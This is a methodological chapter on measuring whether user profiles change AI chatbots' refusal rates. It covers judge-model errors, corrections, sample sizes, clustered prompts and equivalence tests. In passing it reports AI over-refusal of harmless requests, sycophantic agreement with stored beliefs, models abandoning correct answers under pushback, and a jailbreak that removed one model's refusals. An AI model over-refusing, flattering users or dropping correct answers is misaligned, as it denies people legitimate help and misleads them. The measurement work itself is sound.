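Even after a tester rules out chance, wording and model updates, a person or program still has to decide which of thousands of answers are refusals. If more of those decisions are wrong in one condition than in the other, the difference can look like an effect of personalization.

### Phrase lists, trained classifiers and model judges

The simplest method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I can't help" or "I'm sorry". It always gives the same text the same label, but it misses refusals that use other words. In Haq and Saldías's test, nearly all of Gemma's refusals did. The method can also label helpful answers as refusals. For example, a complete answer may begin with "I'm sorry to hear about your diagnosis", which a model is much more likely to write when the profile mentions a diagnosis.

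A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to sort text into fixed categories. It handles varied wording but may do worse on answers unlike those examples. A model judge follows written rules instead, so a tester can define new categories without training a model.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and a trained classifier, WildGuard, to study how users react to refusals. The two agreed on 89% of the answers that both labeled. When OpenAI's content filter blocked the judge's input, Kireyev used WildGuard's label instead. In a personalization study, this substitution could by itself create a difference in measured refusal rates if the filter blocked more answers in one condition.

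A judge model may also fail to follow its written rules. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that departed from the usual ones, and the judges largely kept applying their default standard of what is unsafe. The experiment mostly tested judgments of requests rather than refusals, but a tester who writes "asking for more information is not a refusal" in the judge's instructions should still check some examples to see whether the judge follows the rule.

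### What the model is declining

Several kinds of reply can look like refusals, and some of them are possible, or likely, in only one condition.

| Kind of reply | Invented example | Why its frequency may differ between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the request | "I can't give doses for that drug." | The profile may change the model's decision |
| Declining to play a persona | "I can't speak as a nurse, but the usual dose is 10 mg." | The prompt has to contain a persona |
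| Objecting to a premise | "I don't remember our last chat, but the usual dose is 10 mg." | The prompt has to mention a past chat |
| Asking for context | "How old is the patient?" | The profile may already give the age |
| Answering in part | "Doses vary, so ask a pharmacist about yours." | The profile may prompt extra caution |

A measure of how personalization affects refusals should normally count only the first kind, plus partial answers if the tester's rule counts them. If the judge also counted requests for context, a profile that answered the model's questions in advance would seem to make the model less cautious.

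In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters factual questions, objected to the answers, and had a judge label the models' second replies. The judge labeled some replies as abandoning a correct answer without giving another, but when the researchers checked these replies, they found that between 50% and 99%, depending on the model, were objections to a premise. For example, a model might respond to the claim that its friends disagreed by saying that it had no friends.

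The original wording of the user's objection led to apparent abandonment 0.9% of the time, but three of the four rewordings did so 25% to 30% of the time. The researchers attribute the increase to the rewordings' lack of an explicit request to reconsider. A reworded profile could similarly change the kind of reply a model gives without making it refuse more, although the models in this experiment weren't refusing requests.

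Merging categories can reverse a result. Qwen 2.5 1.5B switched to a wrong answer after a plain objection but not an emotional one on 37 questions, and after an emotional objection but not a plain one on 15. The ratio of emotional to plain was therefore 0.41. When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted abandoned answers, the ratio rose to 1.47, although that result was not statistically significant. Labeling each kind of reply separately lets a tester see whether a change in the refusal rate depends on which kinds count as refusals.

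### Two judges reading the same answers

Partial answers cause much of the disagreement between judges. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers to harmful requests. These are the refusal rates from their labels:

| Rule for partial answers | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as compliance | 87.0% | 80.4% | 6.6 points |
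| Count as refusals | 94.4% | 91.7% | 2.7 points |

With three labels (refusal, partial and compliance), the judges agreed on 89.1% of answers. That sounds high, but most answers were refusals, so even judges that assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 71.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges get from this chance level toward perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.891-0.712}{1-0.712}=0.62$$

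The judges disagreed on 7.8% of answers when classifying them only as full refusals or not. Llama alone labeled 2,520 answers as full refusals, and Claude alone labeled 203. A two-point effect of personalization is about a quarter of the disputed share, so a modest change in how a judge classifies borderline answers could create or hide the effect. Using one judge throughout avoids the 6.6-point gap between judges but doesn't guarantee that the judge is equally strict in both conditions.

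Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are accurate, since both can make the same mistake, and Larsen had no human labels to check them against. Larsen warns that dropping the answers the judges disagree on can leave shared errors in place while removing real variation in borderline answers, which are the ones a profile is most likely to affect.

A judge's reliability can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Claude classified identical answers inconsistently in 3.61% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, but in only 0.44% for Llama 3.1 8B, so an error rate measured on anonymous answers may be wrong for personalized ones.

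### How unequal errors create an effect

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is *θ*, the measured rate is

$$p=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term counts the refusals that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

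Suppose a chatbot truly refuses 20% of requests whether or not it has a user's profile. The judge's sensitivity is 95% in both conditions, but its specificity is 98% for anonymous answers and 92% for personalized ones, perhaps because the judge mistakes personal warnings for refusals. With 1,000 answers in each condition, the counts are as follows.

| | Anonymous | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 200 | 200 |
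| Refusals the judge catches | 190 | 190 |
| False alarms | 16 | 64 |
| Measured refusal rate | 20.6% | 25.4% |

The judge's errors alone have created a 4.8-point effect. Testing more prompts would only make this false effect look more certain. An ordinary accuracy check could miss the problem because the judge classifies about 95% of the 2,000 answers correctly. For the same reason, a single agreement figure, such as the 96.3% for PS-Bench's judge, can't rule out a false effect.

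If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, its errors can't create an effect, but they shrink a real one. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, that factor is 0.93, so a true increase of 10 points would appear as 9.3.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared these two kinds of error in a simulated drug trial with 10,000 patients. The drug's true effect on a side effect was 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. A labeler that made random mistakes 15% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. A second labeler was more accurate overall (93.6%) but missed 25% of side effects in treated patients and only 1% in the others, and its estimate was 0.37. A third, with 93.8% accuracy and roughly the opposite imbalance, gave 1.43. Equal error rates can therefore matter more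 than high accuracy when comparing two groups.

Their reanalysis of a real education trial supports this. Human graders' scores showed that a reading program improved pupils' essays by 0.44 on a standardized scale. When eight language models graded the same essays, the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44.

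### Correcting the measured rates

If a tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the measured rate can run backward. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the anonymous answers, this gives (0.206 − 0.02)/0.93 = 20%. For the personalized answers, it gives (0.254 − 0.08)/0.87 = 20%, so the false effect disappears.

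In practice, the tester has to estimate both error rates by having people label some of the answers from each condition. If they labeled only anonymous answers and the tester used the same error rates for both conditions, the corrected personalized refusal rate in the example would be (0.254 − 0.02)/0.93 = 25.2%. The correction would then increase the false effect from 4.8 to 5.2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in which a judge's error rates differed between two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33.0 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. One model's answers with and without a profile are probably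 more alike than two models' answers, but a tester can't know that the judge's error rates match without checking its labels in both conditions.

Studies don't always have those labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers had made similar points. The labeled sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so the researchers assumed that the judge's error rates would also apply to those pairs. They acknowledge that they didn't test this assumption.

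The correction also adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that accounts for chance variation in both the machine labels and the human ones. If people labeled 100 refusals and 100 non-refusals from each condition, the corrected difference in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points, even with unlimited machine labels. That is larger than the false effect. Nearly all of this error comes from estimating specificity, so labeling more non-refusals would reduce it most.

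Prediction-powered inference uses human labels differently. People label a small random sample of the answers, the judge labels all of them, and the tester calculates

$$\hat\theta=h+\lambda\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *h* is the refusal rate people find in the sample, and *p*<sub>all</sub> and *p*<sub>sample</sub> are the judge's refusal rates for all the answers and for the sample. The weight *λ* sets how much the judge's labels count. Suppose the judge finds 25.4% refusals among all the personalized answers. In a sample of 200, people find 39 refusals (19.5%) and the judge finds 50 (25.0%). With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 19.5 + (25.4 − 25.0) = 19.9%. Comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on the sample reveals the judge's bias, and using the judge's labels for all the answers makes the estimate more precise.

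A refined version, PPI++, sets *λ* to minimize the estimate's uncertainty. If the judge is nearly useless, *λ* approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In the same situation, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero and becomes erratic. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

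Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the mix of answers in the labeled sample differs from that in the full set, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With either method, a tester cannot label only one condition and assume that the other is similar.

The people labeling answers also need to see some that the judge did not call refusals. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a language model that labeled job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels passed a check, but it had missed many better-paid remote jobs, and these omissions led to an estimate of the pay gap that was nearly 40% too low. Checking a sample from both labeled groups, with the model's labels hidden from the person checking, corrected the error. A refusal study can do this in each condition, giving more weight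 to any group it samples less heavily.

Human labels are essential when a judge finds no refusals. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that look for faults in customer-service agents, points out that a reported rate of 0% cannot be used to infer the true rate unless someone has measured how often the judge misses faults.

Fiedler recommends that studies report sensitivity, specificity and the number of human labels, say whether the compared models share those labels, and give confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from labeling. A personalization study would report these separately for each condition.

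### Whether the judge should see the profile

The judge's input, like the model's, can differ between conditions. *PersistBench* tested five models with and without memories on 200 questions designed to draw sycophantic answers, but showed the judge the memories both times, which kept the judge's context the same. The researchers caution that the judge may have marked an answer as agreeing with a stored belief the model had never seen. That would inflate the failure rate of about 30% without memory and make memory's effect look smaller.

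The judge's ordinary errors may have mattered too. Its published precision and recall on 50 human-labeled answers imply that it wrongly failed five of the 19 acceptable ones, or 26%. Nineteen answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but such errors could account for much of the 30%.

In its main results, *PersistBench* also counts a question as failed if any of three answers fails. A rule like this raises the false alarm rate. In the earlier refusal example, the judge's false alarm rate was 2% for anonymous requests and 8% for personalized ones. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three answers would be 5.9% for anonymous requests and 22.1% for personalized ones.

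Hiding the profile from the judge in both conditions, as Yildirim did, also keeps the judge's context the same. It prevents the judge from assessing an answer written without the profile against facts the model didn't have. An answer that opens with "Given your asthma" still reveals the condition to the judge, so the tester needs human labels from both conditions.

Showing the judge the user's profile only when the model saw it is the riskiest choice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of the same health and financial advice with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from about 5 out of 7 without the description to about 3 with it. Since the advice was identical, the whole drop came from the judge's context. If a study showed the judge profiles only for personalized responses,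 a drop like this would look like a change in the model's behavior.

The lower ratings may well be more accurate, although Kempermann and colleagues didn't check them against human ratings. Without the profile, a judge sometimes can't tell whether advice is safe or a refusal is justified, as with the earlier fasting plan. Some answers are also hard to interpret without it. "Stick to the plan from your clinic" may be a complete answer if the profile contains the plan and a refusal if it doesn't.

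For most requests, though, a judge doesn't need the user's profile to tell whether the model declined. A tester can therefore have one judge label refusals without the profile and a second judge use the profile to decide whether each refusal was appropriate. The first judge could mark the few answers that make no sense without the profile as unclear, and people who can see the profile could label them. Dropping these answers would be a mistake because they are likely to be more common in the personalized condition.

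If the judge needs the profile, the tester can measure the profile's influence by having the judge label the same anonymous answers several times with it and several times without it. The answers are identical, so any consistent difference in the labels comes from the judge.

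## How many prompts, runs and profiles a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, a test can have too few prompts to detect a real effect. Suppose the invented chatbot refuses 30 of 100 prompts without a profile and 36 with one. Sixteen prompts change outcome, 11 from an answer to a refusal and five from a refusal to an answer, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.21. A test of this size would usually miss a real six-point effect, so this result is not good evidence that the profile has no effect.

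The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. In this example, the power is only about 32%.

Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. Suppose a profile raises refusals by three points, and a tester uses 200 prompts, 16% of which flip. The power is about 18%. An increase must reach about 5.5 points to be significant, so any significant increase will be at least about 1.8 times the true one.

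### Two sources of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a paired comparison into run-to-run noise and real variation, since a profile may affect some prompts more than others.

As before, let *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* be the refusal probabilities for prompt *i* without and with the profile. The effect on that prompt is *q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*, and *ω*² is the variance of this effect across prompts. A single run has a noise variance of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) without the profile and *q<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*) with it. Call the averages of these over all prompts *σ*<sub>0</sub>² and *σ*<sub>1</sub>². Averaging *K* runs in each condition divides the noise by *K* but leaves *ω*² alone, and averaging over *N* independent prompts divides everything by *N*. The standard error of the measured effect is therefore

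$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{K}\right)}$$

If the tester wants to know about requests of this kind in general, adding prompts always helps, but adding runs stops helping once the noise term is small compared with *ω*². A tester who cares only about these particular prompts can leave out *ω*², and then more runs keep helping. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, draws the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general.

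Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable with one answer per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers. Wang expects averaging to help even more when the systems compared are very similar, which is probably true of one model with and without a profile. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the relative size of the two parts could be different for refusals.

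Lowering the temperature isn't a good substitute for repeated runs. On a test of code understanding, Wang found that run-to-run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and variation between questions dominated at 0.2, while their total stayed about the same.

A tester can estimate the noise from a few runs. With five runs, calculating the variance of each prompt's five answers and averaging over the prompts is much better than comparing the overall refusal rates, which gives only five numbers to work with. In Wang's simulation with 100 prompts, the estimate from overall rates had about 500 times the variance of the per-prompt estimate.

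### Sample sizes for 80% power

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting there, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of prompts gives Miller's formula:

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{K}\right)$$

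With one run per condition, the bracket equals the share of prompts that flip minus *δ*². For small effects *δ*² hardly matters, so the formula is roughly 7.85 times the flip share divided by *δ*². If 16% of prompts flip, the calculation is:

| Effect to detect | Calculation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.08² | 196 |
| 5 points | 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.05² | 502 |
| 3 points | 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.03² | 1,396 |

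A more exact formula for McNemar's test gives 194, 500 and 1,393. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

An unpaired test, which uses different prompts in each condition, needs about 2,750 answers to distinguish refusal rates of 30% and 35%, compared with about 1,000 for the paired test. The variances of the two conditions sum to 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.4375, so each condition needs 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.05², or about 1,370 prompts.

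Miller's best-known example gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference between two models, but the number should be 727. Miller assumes that the models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, the variance of the difference in scores is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, but the calculation uses 1/9.

The next table shows the trade-off between runs and prompts for a five-point effect. It assumes that the two noise terms add up to 0.14 and that *ω*² is 0.02, which gives the effect a standard deviation of about 14 points across prompts.

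| Runs per condition | Standard error with 100 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 502 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 283 | about 1,130 |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 151 | about 1,510 |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 107 | about 2,140 |
| 20 | 1.6 points | 85 | about 3,400 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 points | 63 | – |

If good prompts are plentiful, running many prompts once each requires the fewest answers. If people have to write and check each prompt, running each one five or ten times may be worth the extra answers. With only 50 prompts, the comparison wouldn't reach 80% power here even with unlimited runs.

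*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also points out that one run per prompt can't show how much results vary between runs. The tester gets a valid standard error but can't tell whether more runs would reduce it. A small pilot with several runs per prompt can check this before the main test.

### Prompts that resemble each other

These formulas count independent prompts. Five paraphrases of one request are not independent, because a profile that affects one of them will probably affect the others too. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters to 1 if they are identical. With *m* prompts in each cluster, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

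$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a tester writes five paraphrases of each of 100 requests, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. To match 500 independent prompts, which seemed enough to detect a five-point effect, the tester would need 300 requests with five paraphrases each. Adding paraphrases to the original 100 requests wouldn't be enough, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 100/0.5 = 200 independent prompts.

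In a paired test, *ρ* has to measure the correlation between changes in refusal, not between the refusals themselves. A model may refuse all five paraphrases of a dangerous request in both conditions. Those refusals are perfectly correlated, but this is little evidence of whether a profile would change them together.

Clustering can greatly increase the standard errors of published results. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, and accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34. By that measure, the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%.

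Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well the design effect predicts real errors. A small model answered mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of its scores was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on 100 problems from 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

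With a *ρ* of 0.74 estimated from other problems, the design effect predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √7.66, or 2.8. It actually grew by a factor of about 3.5. Qiu traced the gap to the comparison case, where scores varied unusually little because the 100 templates were a large share of a small pool. Correcting for the size of the pool made the prediction almost exact.

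A tester can't infer the size of *ρ* just from knowing that prompts share a source. Qiu found a typical *ρ* of only 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. To estimate *ρ*, a tester needs a pilot or the results of an earlier study with similar prompts.

### Profiles limit claims about users

Requests sent under one profile also form a cluster, so even 10,000 of them say little about other users.

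Suppose a tester sends the same *N* prompts under each of *M* profiles, with a separate anonymous answer for every pairing. Let *τ*² be the variance between profiles in their average effect, and let *s*² cover run-to-run noise and any reaction peculiar to one prompt under one profile. Then the variance of the overall effect is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\omega^2}{N}+\frac{s^2}{MN}$$

Adding prompts or runs does not reduce the first term. If the standard deviation between profiles is four points and the other values are unchanged (*ω*² = 0.02 and *s*² = 0.14), ten profiles and 100 prompts give a standard error of 2.2 points. Using 1,000 prompts lowers it to 1.4, but no number of prompts can bring it below 1.3.

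With few profiles, the uncertainty is worse than the standard error suggests, because the tester also has to estimate *τ* from those profiles. The confidence interval then has to use Student's *t* distribution, which allows for this. These are the results with unlimited prompts and runs, if the estimated standard deviation is four points:

| Profiles | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
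| 2 | 2.8 points | ±36 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | ±5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| 40 | 0.6 points | ±1.3 points |

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* averages each of its memory results over 7,500 answers but only ten users' histories. For a claim about users in general, its sample size is therefore closer to ten than to 7,500. The calculation also assumes that the profiles are a random sample of users. Forty profiles written by the same language model may share patterns specific to that model, and adding more profiles from it would not remove this bias.

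### Calculating the uncertainty

There are three common ways to account for clusters. The simplest is a cluster-robust standard error. Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be the difference between the two conditions on prompt *i*, and let *D̄* be the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster *c* before squaring them:

$$SE=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar D)\right)^2}$$

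Deviations in a cluster add up and increase the standard error if they all have the same sign, but mostly cancel out if they are unrelated.

The second method is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study. Software draws clusters at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original study had. It then recalculates the effect and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If a study has many requests and many profiles, the software has to draw both at random, keeping all the paraphrases and runs that belong to each request. Drawing individual answers would treat them as independent.

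Both methods fail when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Coverage fell to 53% with 40 programming tasks from two projects, and to zero with tasks from one project, because resampling a single project produces no variation between projects. Widening ordinary intervals by a design effect from pilot data gave 93% to 98% coverage on the same kinds of test.

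A mixed model, the third method, estimates each source of variation separately. For refusals, it could take this form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1-P(\text{refusal})}=\alpha+a_i+(\beta+b_i+c_u)\,x$$

Here *x* is 1 with a profile and 0 without one, *β* is the typical effect of a profile, and *a<sub>i</sub>* allows some prompts to draw more refusals than others. The terms *b<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>u</sub>* allow the effect to differ between prompts and between users. Leaving them out would mean assuming that every profile affects every prompt equally, which would make the interval for *β* too narrow.

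The software treats *a<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>u</sub>* as random draws from a larger population, so that the conclusion can extend beyond the prompts and users tested. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompt wordings the same way, but it treats the choice of model as fixed because researchers usually pick models deliberately and don't want to generalize to all models.

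In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, mixed models often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but mixed models rest on more assumptions. They also can't make up for having too few profiles. In a worked example with simulated data, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimated the variance between only three models as 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With three profiles, an estimate of how much users differ would be about as imprecise.

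### Small samples, floors and ceilings

Most of these calculations rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating the average of a large sample as following a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption in simulations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. In small samples of clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as intended.

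The standard formula for the margin of error fails when the observed refusal rate is 0% or 100%. In Yildirim's study, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the 176 benign tasks when there was no bio. The formula gives this result a margin of error of zero, as if the model could never refuse such a task. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 2.1%.

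In a paired test, the number of flips matters more than the number of prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts and six flips is effectively a small sample, so the exact or mid-p version of McNemar's test is safer than a bell-curve approximation. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies whether running only part of a model weakens its safety, uses Tango's method, designed for paired yes-or-no results, to get a confidence interval for the change.

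Refusal rates near 0% or 100% also leave little room for an effect. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 166 of Yildirim's 176 harmful tasks without a bio, so a profile could have raised its refusal rate by at most 5.7 points. With a jailbreak, DeepSeek 3.2 refused no harmful tasks with any bio or without one. That shows how strong the jailbreak was but is almost no evidence about whether the model responds to profiles.

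A small change in a refusal rate near 100% can still be statistically clear. With the jailbreak, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 167 of the 176 harmful tasks without a bio and all 176 with the bio and disclosure, an increase of only 5.1 percentage points. All nine tasks that changed went from attempted to refused, which gives an exact p-value of 0.004 if the tasks are treated as independent.

A test set with more borderline prompts gives personalization more chances to change the refusal rate, but the result then applies to borderline requests, not to ordinary traffic.

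### Many models and categories

Testing more models or topics makes a false alarm more likely. If a profile has no effect on any of eight models, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 34%. With eight categories of request for each model, there are 64 tests and the chance is 96%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of eight tests needs a p-value below 0.00625. Holm's method is never stricter and is often less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by seven for the second smallest, by six for the third, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

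The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Yildirim used, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. Haiku 4.5's p-value for the effect of the disclosure on benign tasks was 0.077, the second smallest of the eight models, so its corrected value is 0.077 × 8/2, or about 0.31. This method suits a search for effects worth testing again, while Holm's is better for a claim that a particular model treats certain users differently.

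Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. If 16% of prompts flip, detecting a five-point effect takes about 820 prompts at the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests, instead of 500 without correction. A test of a single model on Yildirim's 176 tasks would have had about 76% power to detect an eight-point effect without correction, but only about 47% at the Bonferroni threshold. The actual power would be lower because many of the tasks are versions of each other. A nonsignificant result after correction is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size.

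Choosing the main comparisons in advance keeps the number of tests down. *SafeStart* names 21 main tests, covering seven models and three ways of framing the requests, and applies Holm's method to them. It labels most of its other tests exploratory. A personalization study could have a single main test, such as a test of the average effect over all models, and treat tests of individual models and categories as exploratory.

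### Showing that a profile has no effect

A company that wants to show its chatbot treats users with and without a diagnosis alike needs an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. A high p-value can't establish equal treatment.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is above the lower margin and one for whether it is below the upper margin. If each uses a 5% threshold, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. In the example with 100 prompts, the effect was six points with a standard error of four, so the interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6. This shows neither a difference nor equivalence within five points.

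Claims of equivalence are often made without a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found none with a margin declared in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, but one version was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems.

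The true requirement is higher. Singh's formula multiplies the flip share by (1.645 + 0.84)² and divides by the square of the margin. This gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, but equivalence requires passing both, and the chance of that is only about 60% if the true difference is zero. For 80% power overall, 0.84 has to become 1.28, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems. With 16% of prompts flipping, a refusal test would need:

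| Margin | Prompts needed if the true effect is zero |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | about 550 |
| ±3 points | about 1,520 |
| ±2 points | about 3,430 |

If the profile has a small effect that is still within the margin, the test needs even more.

Choosing a margin requires judging how large a difference would matter. *SafeStart* uses three points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five, because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of three and seven. For over-refusal, even three points may be too wide. If a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests from most users and 4% from users who mention a diagnosis, the second group is refused twice as often, yet the two rates would count as equivalent in a large enough test.

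Ignoring clusters is especially risky in an equivalence test because it makes the confidence interval too narrow, and a narrower interval is more likely to fit within the equivalence margin. A company that sent thousands of paraphrases under two profiles could easily pass the test without learning much about its users.
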